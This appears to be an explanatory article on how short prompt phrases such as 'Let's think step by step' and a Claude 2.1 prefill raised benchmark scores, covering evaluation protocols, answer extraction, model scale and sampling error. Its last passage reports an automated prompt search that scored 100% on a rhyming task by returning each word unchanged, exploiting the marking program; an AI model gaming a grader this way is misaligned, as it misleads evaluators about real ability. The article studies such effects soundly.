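# Single-phrase prompt additions that produced large score jumps after a model's release

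## What is a single-phrase score jump, and how can a prompt change a score?

A single-phrase score jump is a large rise in a language model's test score from adding a few words to the prompt, the text the model receives, without changing the model. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added "Let's think step by step" and raised an OpenAI model's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems. In *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*, published in December 2023, the software developer Willison (2023) noted that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had added "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:" and raised Claude 2.1's score from 27% to 98% on a test of finding one sentence in a very long text.

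Such gains are usually measured in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. The gain was 61 points in the arithmetic case and 71 in the retrieval case. MultiArith, the arithmetic test, has 600 problems, so a gain of 61 points means 366 more correct answers, from 106 to about 472.

### Which cases count

A case counts as a single-phrase score jump when it meets three conditions. First, the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it turns input into output, do not change. Second, the edit to the prompt is a few words long and is the same for every question in the test. Third, someone had already published a score for the model or its family, or evaluators had come to treat some score as the model's level.

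Keeping the weights fixed rules out fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of the task. Fine-tuning can also change scores a lot, but this is unsurprising because it changes the weights.

The limit to a few all-purpose words rules out most prompt engineering. Evaluators often put worked examples before the question. A prompt with a few examples is called few-shot, and one with none is zero-shot. Good examples can raise a score a lot, especially if they spell out the reasoning, but someone has to write new ones for each kind of task. The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context "prompt hack" shows the weirdness of LLMs* mentions Microsoft's Medprompt alongside the Claude case, but Medprompt is a multistep prompting process for medical questions and is too elaborate to count.

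The two main cases differ a little on the earlier score, which was public for Claude 2.1. Greg Kamradt had placed statements at various points in a long file of Paul Graham's essays and tested whether the model could retrieve them. The Decoder's *Anthropic's best Claude 2.1 feature suffers the same fate as GPT-4 Turbo* reported that retrieval dropped off sharply above about 90,000 tokens. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, a word or part of a word, and a model's context window is the most tokens it can take in at once. Claude 2.1's window holds 200,000 tokens, which Anthropic converts to roughly 150,000 words or over 500 pages, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's ChatGPT rival Claude can now analyze 150,000 words in one prompt*.

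In the arithmetic case, the earlier published scores were for the model's family, GPT-3. The model tested was text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, which means OpenAI had trained it further to follow requests. Published GPT-3 results on problems of this kind came from fine-tuning or few-shot prompts, and Kojima and colleagues point out that the main earlier paper on written-out reasoning gave no zero-shot figures. Kojima and colleagues therefore measured the 17.7% themselves, in the same study as the 78.7%, and nobody had previously announced it as the model's limit.

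Two sets of problems matter for that case. MultiArith comes from *Solving General Arithmetic Word Problems* (Roy and Roth, 2016), which used it to test an automatic solver on problems with more than one operation. MultiArith's 600 items come from the worksheet site commoncoresheets.com, according to the survey *The Gap of Semantic Parsing* (2018). GSM8K, which is harder, comes from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). It contains 8,500 grade-school problems written by people, which take two to eight steps each and need nothing beyond early algebra. Evaluators test on 1,319 of them.

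### One question through a benchmark run

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, usually with known answers, and a program normally runs it. The program reflects choices about which items to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the model and how to score its responses. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, calls these choices the evaluation protocol.

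In one MultiArith problem, Megan gets 11 pieces of candy from neighbours and 5 from her older sister. If she eats 8 a day, how long will the candy last? The right answer is 2 days.

The program inserts this question into a prompt template, a fixed text with a slot for the question. In the zero-shot baseline of Kojima and colleagues, the template puts "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it, then opens the answer with "The answer (arabic numerals) is". The edited template keeps "Q:" and "A:" but opens the answer with "Let's think step by step." The question about Megan and the other 599 problems stay the same.

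The phrase reads like an instruction, but in this template it is the first sentence of the model's own reply. The Claude edit sits in the same spot. Chat models keep the user's message and the reply in separate slots, and Anthropic let users write the opening words of the reply themselves, which it calls prefill. The model then continues from where those words leave off, as Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* explains. (Claude 4.6 and later models no longer accept a prefill, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a software maker's release note.)

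The model then generates text one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far, including the template's words and its own output. The program adds one token and repeats the step. Kojima and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, which means the program always takes the most probable token, so the choice involves no chance.

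A few opening words can change a score mainly by changing what the model is likely to write next. After "The answer (arabic numerals) is", the likeliest continuation is a number, and the model has to produce it straight away. For Megan's candy it produced "3 days". After "Let's think step by step", the likeliest continuation is a sentence about candy. The model wrote that 11 and 5 make 16 pieces, which last two days at 8 a day. When it reached the division, the 16 was already in the text it was working from. A year earlier, Cobbe and colleagues had measured how much accuracy a fine-tuned model loses by skipping such steps. Their GPT-3 model with 6 billion weights scored 5.2% on GSM8K when trained to give only the final answer, against 20.6% when trained to write out its solution.

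The opening words of a reply can also determine whether the model answers at all. Anthropic's researchers inserted a sentence declaring November 21 "National Needle Hunting Day" into the middle of a legal text. According to The Decoder, when a user asked about the holiday, Claude 2.1 would not confirm it based on one out-of-place sentence. A retrieval test counts such a refusal as a wrong answer. If the reply already begins with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:", the natural continuation is to copy out the sentence.

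The next step is answer extraction, which picks the final answer out of the model's text. The marking program needs a bare answer such as "2", but the model has written a paragraph. Kojima and colleagues ran the model a second time, on the question plus its reasoning plus the phrase "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and had the program take the first number in the result. This rule is crude, so if the model writes "probably 375 and 376", the program records 375. But the second pass can also recover an answer from a reply that was cut off. The setup capped replies at 128 tokens, and one printed example breaks off mid-sentence just after the model works out a total of 28. The second pass still returns 28.

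At this stage a few words can change a score without improving the model's reasoning. StrategyQA is a set of 2,290 yes-or-no questions that require some inference from general knowledge. The zero-shot baseline scored 12.7% with "The answer (Yes or No) is" as the answer phrase and 54.3% with "The answer is". Guessing would get about half of the questions right, so the 12.7% is unlikely to reflect what the model knew. Most likely, many replies to the longer phrase contained no "yes" or "no" for the program to find. The scores were similar on a second yes-or-no test, which involves tracking a coin through several flips, at 12.8% with the longer phrase and 53.8% with the shorter one. On both tests, the shorter phrase seems to have made more of the answers readable to the program, which raised the score to roughly chance.

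The size of a jump can be misleading because it depends on the baseline. With "Let's think step by step" and the default answer phrase, the model scored 54.8% on StrategyQA, which is 42 points above the 12.7% baseline but only 0.5 points above the 54.3% baseline.

Marking is easy for arithmetic, where the program compares two numbers. Free text is harder to mark because a right answer can be worded in many ways. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) calls this the field's "Key Problem" and points out that the best automatic tools for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models being tested. Kamradt used GPT-4 to mark Claude's replies. A phrase that gets a model to quote the hidden sentence word for word probably also makes the reply easier to mark.

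Last, the program averages. Each reply earns a 1 or a 0, and for a test of N questions

score = (mark₁ + mark₂ + … + mark_N) / N.

The average can be computed in more than one way. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, Biderman and colleagues note that averaging over questions and averaging over subjects give results several percentage points apart. The average also doesn't show why some answers scored zero. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that formatting errors and subtle refusals may not be visible in aggregate figures, and advises evaluators to read the transcripts.

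An average can rise by 60 points only if a great many items change, so it matters why the model got those zeros. Suppose a model fails 480 of 600 problems. No single phrase will help much if each failure has its own cause, such as an odd word or a misread quantity. But if most of the failures share a cause, such as having no room to work or writing in a form the program cannot parse, a phrase added to every prompt can remove that cause from all of them at once.

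### A score belongs to a model and a procedure

The 17.7% score on MultiArith is the share of problems that text-davinci-002 answered correctly zero-shot, with "The answer (arabic numerals) is" after "A:", using greedy decoding and a program that took the first number in the reply as the answer. The figure has no definite meaning unless all of these conditions are given.

The prompt can change a score substantially even when nobody adds a clever phrase. Biderman and colleagues tested the same models on ARC, a multiple-choice test, using two common prompt styles. In the cloze style, the model sees only the question, and the program checks which answer text the model rates as the most probable continuation. In the other style, the prompt lists the options under letters and the model has to pick a letter. Mixtral-8x7B scored 56.7% in the cloze style and 81.3% with letters. GPT-NeoX-20B, an older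 model, fell from 38.0% to 26.6%, which is about what guessing among four options would give. An evaluator who used only letters would conclude that GPT-NeoX-20B could do little better than guess, and one who used only the cloze style would underestimate Mixtral's best score by about 25 points.

There is also no agreed prompt template. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, compares four software libraries on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, and finds that each uses a different template. One ends with "Let's think step by step", another tells the model to think step by step before answering, and the other two have no such line. The default temperature, which sets how random the choice of tokens is, ranges from 0 to 1 across the four libraries.

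Parts of the test procedure outside the prompt can also change a score. In tau-bench, for example, a second model plays the user. According to Epoch AI, the model developer Minimax reported that tau-bench scores differed by 23 percentage points between its own programming interface and the standard one, with the same weights and questions.

Published scores rarely come with enough detail to tell such things apart. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 100,000 reported results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the run, such as the temperature or the prompt template.

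## How did "Let's think step by step" raise arithmetic scores in 2022?

The phrase built on a method that Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google published in January 2022 in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They changed the examples that evaluators put before a test question. At the time, a few-shot prompt for arithmetic usually paired each example question with a bare answer. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 more, and the answer is simply 11. Wei and colleagues kept the question but rewrote the answer to first work out that 2 cans of 3 hold 6 balls and then add 5 and 6. They used the term "chain of thought" for the reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer.

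They wrote eight examples of this sort by hand and used the same eight on almost all their arithmetic tests. These examples raised the GSM8K score of Google's PaLM 540B, a model with 540 billion weights, from 17.9% to 56.9%. In early trials, ordinary prompting, with examples that gave only the answers, did not catch up when the number of examples went from 8 to 16.

Every prompt in that study contained examples, so it didn't show what a large model would do without them. Kojima and colleagues tested this in April and May 2022. Their method replaced the eight examples with one sentence, and they also ran prompts with the examples for comparison.

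### Two prompts for each question

Kojima and colleagues ran the model twice on every question. They first used a prompt ending in "Let's think step by step." to get its reasoning. To get the answer, they then used a second prompt that repeated all the text so far and ended in "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is".

One MultiArith problem concerns a boy called Kaleb, who buys 14 boxes of chocolates and gives 5 of them to his little brother. Each box has 6 pieces inside. How many pieces does Kaleb still have? After the reasoning prompt, text-davinci-002 wrote that 14 boxes meant 84 pieces, that the 5 boxes he gave away meant 30 pieces, and that he still had 54:

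14 × 6 = 84

5 × 6 = 30

84 − 30 = 54

The answer prompt then returned 54, which is correct.

The ordinary zero-shot test used a single prompt, which ended in "The answer (arabic numerals) is". This is a direct-answer protocol, a test procedure that asks for, or scores, only the final answer and leaves no room for written reasoning. In this case nothing stopped the model from writing more after its first number, but the marking rule ignored whatever came later. On a GSM8K problem about chicken feed, for instance, PaLM continued the direct prompt with "15 + 25 + 20 = 60". A program that takes the first number would record 15. (The right answer was 20, so PaLM lost nothing by it here.)

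Running the model twice can also lose a correct answer. Given the chicken problem with "Let's think step by step", PaLM correctly worked out that the chickens needed 20 more cups of feed. It then started an unrelated sentence about the distributive property. When given the answer prompt, it returned 12, which the evaluators marked wrong.

### The scores

The table sets the phrase beside the other ways of testing the same models. The few-shot scores for PaLM come from Wei and colleagues.

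| Model | Prompt | MultiArith (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | No examples, immediate answer | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| text-davinci-002 | Eight examples with bare answers | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| text-davinci-002 | "Let's think step by step", no examples | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| text-davinci-002 | Eight examples with reasoning | 93.0 | 48.7 |
| GPT-3 175B, fine-tuned on GSM8K | No examples, written solution | – | 33 |
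| PaLM 540B | No examples, immediate answer | 25.5 | 12.5 |
| PaLM 540B | Eight examples with bare answers | – | 17.9 |
| PaLM 540B | "Let's think step by step", no examples | 66.1 | 43.0 |
| PaLM 540B | Eight examples with reasoning | – | 56.9 |

Adding the phrase raised text-davinci-002's score on GSM8K from about 137 correct answers out of 1,319 to about 537. PaLM, a model from a different company, gained about as much on GSM8K and 41 points on MultiArith, so the effect was probably not a quirk of how OpenAI had trained one model.

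With the phrase, the model scored more than twice as high on both tests as it did with eight bare-answer examples. Two such examples gave 33.7% on MultiArith and 15.6% on GSM8K, practically the same as eight. An evaluator who suspected the model could do better and added more examples would have seen the score stay flat, and might reasonably have concluded that the model had reached its limit.

Prompts with eight worked examples still scored higher than the phrase, by 14 points on MultiArith and 8 on GSM8K. Two worked examples matched the phrase on GSM8K, at 41.3%, and beat it on MultiArith, at 84.8%. Combining the phrase with all eight examples gave 92.8% on MultiArith and 51.5% on GSM8K, so the phrase added little or nothing to the examples. Most of the gain seems to come from getting the model to write out its working, which both methods do. The examples also show the model what good working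 looks like and where to stop.

Prompts with reasoned examples did not do better on every problem. In the problem about Kaleb's chocolates, the run with eight reasoned examples correctly found 84 pieces, but then subtracted 5 boxes as if they were 5 pieces and answered 79.

With "Let's think step by step" and no calculator, text-davinci-002 scored 40.7% on GSM8K, higher than the fine-tuned GPT-3's 33%. Cobbe and colleagues had trained that GPT-3 on about 7,500 of GSM8K's own practice problems, teaching it to write out solutions and use a calculator. But text-davinci-002 was a later model with further training, so some of the difference probably comes from the model rather than the phrase. Fine-tuning also did better, at 55%, when a second model, trained to judge solutions, picked the best of many attempts.

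Still, the result was far from what people expected at the time. In October 2021, Cobbe and colleagues made what they called a naive extrapolation from their fine-tuning results, and estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ weights, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to solve 80% of GSM8K. Seven months later, PaLM, with about three times as many weights as GPT-3, reached 70.1% using the phrase and no fine-tuning. To get this score, Kojima and colleagues had it solve each problem 40 times and took the most common answer.

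### Was the low baseline a marking problem?

On StrategyQA, the yes-or-no test, a shorter answer phrase removed almost all of the apparent gain. Kojima and colleagues ran the same check on arithmetic by replacing "The answer (arabic numerals) is" with "The answer is". The MultiArith baseline rose from 17.7% to 22.7%, and the score with step-by-step reasoning rose from 78.7% to 79.3%, so the gain fell from 61 points to about 57. On GSM8K, the gain fell from 30 points to 28. The wording of the answer phrase therefore explains at most a few points of the arithmetic jump.

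However, both answer phrases make the model answer immediately. Kojima and colleagues reported no score for a prompt that ended in "A:" with no answer phrase after it. Some replies to that prompt might have included working, so an ordinary user who typed in the questions might have got more than 17.7% of the answers right.

For PaLM on GSM8K, Kojima and colleagues also compared the two prompts problem by problem:

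| | Right with immediate answer | Wrong with immediate answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with the phrase** | 7.7% | 35.3% |
| **Wrong with the phrase** | 4.8% | 52.1% |

With the phrase, PaLM solved about 466 problems it had missed without it, and missed about 63 it had solved. In a few of those 63, PaLM output only blank lines after the phrase. In others, its reasoning led to a wrong answer. In one problem, Marissa is hiking a 12-mile trail. She covers 4 miles in the first hour and 2 in the second, and wants to average 4 miles per hour overall. That gives her three hours in total, so she has to walk the last 6 miles in one hour, at 6 miles per hour. PaLM got this right when it answered immediately. With the phrase, it divided the remaining 6 miles by the target speed of 4, got an hour and a half, and concluded that she should walk at 4 miles per hour.

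The overall score hides losses like this because it shows only the net gain of 30.5 points. More than half of the problems were also too hard for PaLM with either prompt.

### Why written steps help

PaLM and the GPT-3 models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer works on the output of the one below, and the top layer produces the probabilities for the next token. Easy and hard questions go through the same number of layers, so a model that has to answer at once cannot spend more computation on a harder problem. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) gave this as part of the reason language models struggled with calculations.

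Writing out the steps gets around the limit because the model runs through all its layers again for every token. In the Kaleb problem, text-davinci-002 wrote 41 words before it reached "54", so it ran through its layers at least 41 times. It could also use the text it had already written. The 84 and the 30 were both there when it came to the subtraction, so it did not have to work them out again or hold them in its internal state. Nye and colleagues suggested that writing a number down also helps by rounding it off. Inside the network, a half-computed value is a long list of numbers that can be slightly off, and small errors can build up. Once the model has written "84", the next step starts from exactly 84.

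Before anyone tried "Let's think step by step" on text-davinci-002, "Show Your Work: Scratchpads for Intermediate Computation with Language Models" tested whether writing out intermediate steps helped a model with 137 billion parameters. The model saw four examples in the prompt and then had to evaluate polynomials such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1. It got 8.8% right when the examples gave only the result, and 20.1% when they worked out each term first.

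Later papers formalized this argument. Before its first output token, a transformer with L layers can carry out at most about L operations in which each depends on the result of the last. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that if the model writes T tokens before answering, this limit grows with T. Since L is fixed when the model is built and T is not, a model that writes out steps can solve problems that no model of fixed depth can solve directly, given some standard but unproved assumptions about which problems are hard for computers. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) found that a model gains little if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the problem's length. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer with no limit on its steps can in principle run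 any computer program, because it can use its own output to keep track of the program's state.

These theorems do not fully explain the 2022 scores. Kaleb's problem takes three operations, and a model the size of text-davinci-002 has dozens of layers, so the theorems do not rule out solving it in a single pass. The scores seem to have depended on how much the model had learned to do in one pass, apparently about one operation. When answering immediately, it scored 74.6% on SingleEq and 72.2% on AddSub, two sets of easier problems that do not need several steps, but 17.7% on MultiArith. The phrase made little difference on SingleEq and AddSub.

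In another problem, Katie buys 5 roses and 5 daisies at 6 dollars each. With the phrase, text-davinci-002 worked out 30 dollars for the roses, then 30 for the daisies, then 60 in total. With the eight reasoned examples, it correctly set the problem up as 5 × 6 + 5 × 6, but tried to do all three operations at once and got 90. Kojima and colleagues found that calculation mistakes made up about a quarter of the errors in the run with examples, compared with 8% of the errors they sampled from the run with the phrase.

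### Do the steps matter, or just the extra text?

Wei and colleagues tested whether any extra text before the answer would help, simply by giving the model more passes through its layers. Using GSM8K with PaLM and an older Google model, LaMDA, they changed the examples so that the model would write a row of dots before answering, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. Accuracy stayed at about the level of ordinary few-shot prompting. This fits the account above, because a dot, unlike an "84", records no result that the next step can use. However, neither model had been trained to use dots to calculate, so the test does not prove that extra passes are useless in themselves.

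The model has to write the steps before the answer so that it can use them. Wei and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning only helped the model recall relevant knowledge. They put the reasoning after the answer in the examples, and accuracy was again about the same as with no reasoning.

Prompt examples that gave only an equation and then the answer helped on problems of one or two steps, where the equation is easy to read off from the question, but not much on GSM8K. In one GSM8K problem, Mike scores 4 points in 20 minutes of ping pong and 25% more in the next 20. LaMDA wrote the equation (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6, taking 25% of the minutes instead of the points and also getting the sum wrong. When it wrote in sentences, it found 5 points for the second half and the correct total of 9. So part of the benefit on harder problems comes from working out what the question means, one clause at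 a time, before doing any arithmetic.

When the models answered correctly, their written steps usually led to the answer. A right answer can also come from bad reasoning, which would make the steps look more useful than they are. Kojima and colleagues read 50 of the correct MultiArith answers that text-davinci-002 gave with the phrase and judged the reasoning sound in 47. Wei and colleagues had found much the same for LaMDA on GSM8K, where 48 of 50 correct answers followed from correct reasoning.

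With "Let's think step by step," text-davinci-002 made about 128 errors on MultiArith, three times as many as the 42 it made with eight worked examples in the prompt. Kojima and colleagues read 50 of the errors made with the phrase and found mistakes in logic in 34. In some of these, the model reached the right answer and then kept going. In one problem, Adam buys 13 tickets at 9 dollars each and has 4 left after riding the ferris wheel. The model calculated that he had used 9 tickets, worth 81 dollars, which was the answer. It then subtracted 81 from the 117 dollars he had spent on all the tickets and answered 36. In other cases, it restated the question without reasoning, then gave a wrong answer.

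Nothing in the procedure could catch such errors. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that writing out steps preserves earlier results but does not verify that each step follows from the one before. Cobbe and colleagues had already seen this problem in their fine-tuned models, which had no way to correct a mistake once they had written it, so their solutions rarely recovered from errors.

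## Did the gain depend on the exact words, the model or the task?

The gain from "Let's think step by step" depended heavily on the model and the task, and less on the exact words. Kojima and colleagues repeated the MultiArith test on text-davinci-002 with 15 other phrases in the same position. They also tried the original phrase on 11 other tasks and 16 other models.

### Sixteen phrases on the same 600 problems

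Nine of the phrases encouraged reasoning, four discouraged or misdirected it, and three had nothing to do with the problem.

| Phrase | Kind | MultiArith (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | encouraging | 78.7 |
| First, | encouraging | 77.3 |
| Let's think about this logically. | encouraging | 74.5 |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | encouraging | 72.2 |
| Let's be realistic and think step by step. | encouraging | 70.8 |
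| Let's think like a detective step by step. | encouraging | 70.3 |
| Let's think | encouraging | 57.5 |
| Before we dive into the answer, | encouraging | 55.7 |
| The answer is after the proof. | encouraging | 45.7 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | misleading | 18.8 |
| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | misleading | 18.7 |
| Let's count the number of "a" in the question. | misleading | 16.7 |
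| By using the fact that the earth is round, | misleading | 9.3 |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | irrelevant | 17.5 |
| Abrakadabra! | irrelevant | 15.5 |
| It's a beautiful day. | irrelevant | 13.1 |
| (no phrase, immediate answer) | | 17.7 |

The prompt "First," did almost as well as "Let's think step by step", although it is not an instruction and doesn't mention thinking or steps. It begins a sentence that more or less has to continue with a first step. On the problem about Megan's candy, the model continued with "we need to find the total number of pieces", added 11 and 5, and got the right answer of 2 days.

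"Let's think" scored 21 points lower than the full phrase. The model can continue it without working through the problem. On the candy problem, the model continued the phrase with "about this in terms of days", wrote that Megan would receive candy for 16 days, and answered 16.

The irrelevant phrases served as a control. In the step-by-step runs, unlike the immediate-answer baseline, the model also ran twice and could write up to 128 tokens before answering. Either change might have raised the score by itself. The runs with irrelevant phrases included both changes and still scored no higher than the baseline, so the two-stage procedure alone did not produce the gain. After "It's a beautiful day." the model wrote nothing about Megan's candy before answering 8.

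Some correct answers in these runs were luck. After "Abrakadabra!" the model wrote that the candy would last 2.75 days. Given the second prompt, it answered 2, which the program marked as correct.

The 18.7% score for "Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer." is hard to interpret, because a model that followed the phrase perfectly would score zero. On the candy problem, the model's output reached 3 days, labeled that incorrect, and gave 4 as the final answer.

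### Which differences between phrases mean something?

Kojima and colleagues reported no error bars, on the grounds that greedy decoding involves no randomness. Running the same phrase on the same problems should indeed give the same score again. But the 600 problems are only a sample of the problems that someone could have written, and a different 600 would have given a slightly different score. The usual estimate of this sampling error, for a score p on N problems, is

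√(p(1 − p)/N) = √(0.787 × 0.213/600) ≈ 0.017,

or about 1.7 percentage points. The difference between two scores near 78% has a larger error, about 2.4 points, because both scores are uncertain. (The true figure is probably somewhat smaller, since every phrase faced the same problems.) A difference of less than about 5 points, or two standard errors, is therefore weak evidence that one phrase is better than another.

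By this standard, "Let's think step by step." is not measurably better than "First,", and there is only weak evidence that it beats "Let's think about this logically." It probably does beat "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps.", which scored 6.5 points lower. Its lead over "Let's think" is about eight standard errors, too large to be chance. Most of the differences among the low scores are noise, but the phrase about the round earth does seem to make the model worse.

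Reporting the best of several phrases adds an upward bias, because chance probably raised the winning score. If all 16 phrases were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would be, on average, 1.77 standard errors above the true level, or about 3 points.

That is close to a worst case, because the phrases were clearly not equally good, and a set of problems that happens to suit one phrase will tend to suit the others too. Kojima and colleagues also ran the seven misleading and irrelevant phrases in August 2022, months after the main experiments, so they had no part in the original choice. If the choice was only between the top two phrases, the expected bias is about 1 point. Even a bias of 3 points would matter little for a gain of 61, though it would make the exact ranking of the best phrases unreliable.

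### Only the largest models gained

The phrase did not help small models. The table gives MultiArith scores for five models, including those with the eight worked examples that Wei and colleagues wrote.

| Model | Immediate answer (%) | With the phrase (%) | With eight worked examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion weights | 1.5 | 2.3 | 6.3 |
| OPT, 13 billion weights | 3.7 | 2.2 | – |
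| GPT-3, 175 billion weights | 3.3 | 19.0 | 44.3 |
| text-davinci-001 | 8.0 | 47.8 | 36.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | 17.7 | 78.7 | 93.0 |

Kojima and colleagues tested eight models with 13 billion weights or fewer on MultiArith, and the phrase changed none of their scores by more than 1.7 points. On GSM8K, the phrase raised the score of Google's PaLM from 2.1% to 2.4% at 8 billion weights, from 7.0% to 10.5% at 62 billion, and from 12.5% to 43.0% at 540 billion. Wei and colleagues had found that worked examples also helped only large models.

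The small models failed in different ways. GPT-J, with 6 billion weights, continued the phrase with "Step 1: Step 2: Step 3:" and reached Step 25 without putting anything in the steps. The 6.7-billion-weight GPT-3 wrote out steps but got them wrong. Given a problem about a boy who buys 2 boxes of chocolates and 5 boxes of caramels, with 4 pieces in each box, it multiplied 4 by 4 and 5 by 5, added the results and got 41 instead of 28.

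Further training, and not only size, seems to have made the phrase much more effective. The phrase added 16 points for the 175-billion-weight GPT-3, 40 for text-davinci-001 and 61 for text-davinci-002. The last two are instruction-tuned models whose sizes OpenAI never published, but Kojima and colleagues say they differ from each other in their fine-tuning data. On text-davinci-001, the phrase beat the eight worked examples by 11 points. It is unclear what in the training made the phrase more effective, and Kojima and colleagues list the lack of public information about training data as a limitation of their study.

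### Tasks with several steps gained, and others did not

The next table gives text-davinci-002's scores on all 12 tasks. The first two score columns use each task's default answer phrase, such as "The answer (Yes or No) is", and the last two use the plain "The answer is".

| Task | Immediate (%) | With the phrase (%) | Immediate, plain (%) | With the phrase, plain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleEq (easy arithmetic) | 74.6 | 78.0 | 78.7 | 78.7 |
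| AddSub (easy arithmetic) | 72.2 | 69.6 | 77.0 | 74.7 |
| MultiArith | 17.7 | 78.7 | 22.7 | 79.3 |
| GSM8K | 10.4 | 40.7 | 12.5 | 40.5 |
| AQUA-RAT (multiple-choice algebra) | 22.4 | 33.5 | 22.4 | 31.9 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 58.8 | 62.1 | 58.7 | 63.7 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 68.8 | 64.6 | 72.6 | 64.0 |
| StrategyQA | 12.7 | 54.8 | 54.3 | 52.3 |
| Date Understanding | 49.3 | 67.5 | 33.6 | 61.8 |
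| Shuffled Objects (tracking swaps) | 31.3 | 52.4 | 29.7 | 52.9 |
| Last Letters | 0.2 | 57.6 | – | – |
| Coin Flip | 12.8 | 91.4 | 53.8 | 87.8 |

The biggest gains came on tasks with several easy steps. In Last Letters, the model has to join the last letters of four names, so Vinny, Landon, Miguel and Caitlyn give "ynln". When text-davinci-002 answered at once, it got 1 out of 500 right. With the phrase, it listed each name's last letter before joining them and got 288 right.

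The differences on SingleEq and AddSub are within sampling error. Kojima and colleagues counted SVAMP among the tasks with a substantial gain, which seems generous, since 3.3 points on 1,000 problems is only about 1.5 standard errors. PaLM also scored 63.1% on SVAMP both with and without the phrase.

The phrase doesn't help on easy problems partly because it encourages the model to keep calculating after it has reached the answer. In the earlier example of Adam's ferris wheel tickets, text-davinci-002 reached the right answer, 81 dollars, and then did an unnecessary subtraction. Kojima and colleagues found an unnecessary step in 5 of the 50 MultiArith errors they read from runs with the phrase, compared with 1 of the 42 errors made with eight worked examples. The same thing happened on an AddSub problem in which Melanie, who already owns 4 video games, buys three more for a total of $22.58.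 The model added the prices correctly, then subtracted 4 for the games she already had and answered $18.58.

On CommonsenseQA the phrase lowered the score, by 4 points with the default answer phrase and almost 9 with the plain one. One question asks where a well-used toy car is likely to be. When the model had to answer immediately, it chose "child's room", which is the answer marked correct. With the phrase, it reasoned that a child's room is usually in a house, and chose "house". That answer is defensible, but the test accepts only one. On other questions the model settled on several options and replied "B, C, and D", and the program took the first. Kojima and colleagues read 50 correct answers and found that 11 rested on faulty reasoning, mostly because the model had listed several options and the first happened to be right.

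### How much of each jump came from marking?

Coin Flip shows the largest gain in the table, 79 points, but about half of it did not come from reasoning. As on StrategyQA, the longer answer phrase seems to have produced many immediate answers that the program could not parse.

With the plain answer wording, the StrategyQA gain disappears, but the phrase still adds 34 points on Coin Flip. That makes sense because the task involves following a coin through four turns.

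The plain wording, "The answer is", did not always help the baseline. On Date Understanding, a multiple-choice test, it lowered the immediate-answer score from 49.3% to 33.6%, which raised the apparent gain from 18 points to 28. The default wording, "Among A through F, the answer is", prompts the model for a letter. With the plain wording, the model could write out a date instead, but the program searched for a capital letter. Using one answer phrase for every task would therefore have understated the baseline on at least one of them.

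Of the jumps above 40 points that Kojima and colleagues could test with both answer phrases, only the one on MultiArith was almost unaffected by marking.

The effect of worked examples depends on the task in a different way. Kojima and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 reasoned examples from CommonsenseQA and tested it on arithmetic. On AQUA-RAT, which is also multiple-choice, the score rose from 22.4% to 31.9%, close to the 33.5% with the phrase. On MultiArith, which requires a numerical answer, the score reached only 27.0%, compared with 78.7% with the phrase. Examples seem to teach the model an answer format as well as the reasoning, while the phrase doesn't specify a format.

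### Searching for a better phrase

People had written all 16 of these phrases by hand, so there could easily have been better ones. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, had a language model propose candidates. They first collected the reasoning that text-davinci-002 had written after "Let's think step by step." and threw out every case with a wrong answer. They then searched for a phrase starting with "Let's" that made the remaining, correct reasoning as probable as possible. In symbols, they looked for the phrase ρ with the highest average value of

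log P(correct reasoning | question, ρ).

The winning phrase in Zhou and colleagues' search was "Let's work this out in a step by step way to be sure we ..." It raised the score on MultiArith from 78.7% to 82.0% and on GSM8K from 40.7% to 43.0%. Both gains are smaller than two standard errors. The search also used reasoning from the same 12 tasks on which the phrase was then scored, which favours the new phrase a little. It improved the score on 6 of the 12.

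Automatic search can raise a score without making the model any better at the task, as another of their tests showed. The task was to find a word that rhymes with a given word. An instruction to write a rhyming word scored 55%. The search selected an instruction to return the same word with a capital letter, which scored 100% because the marking program counted every word as rhyming with itself.

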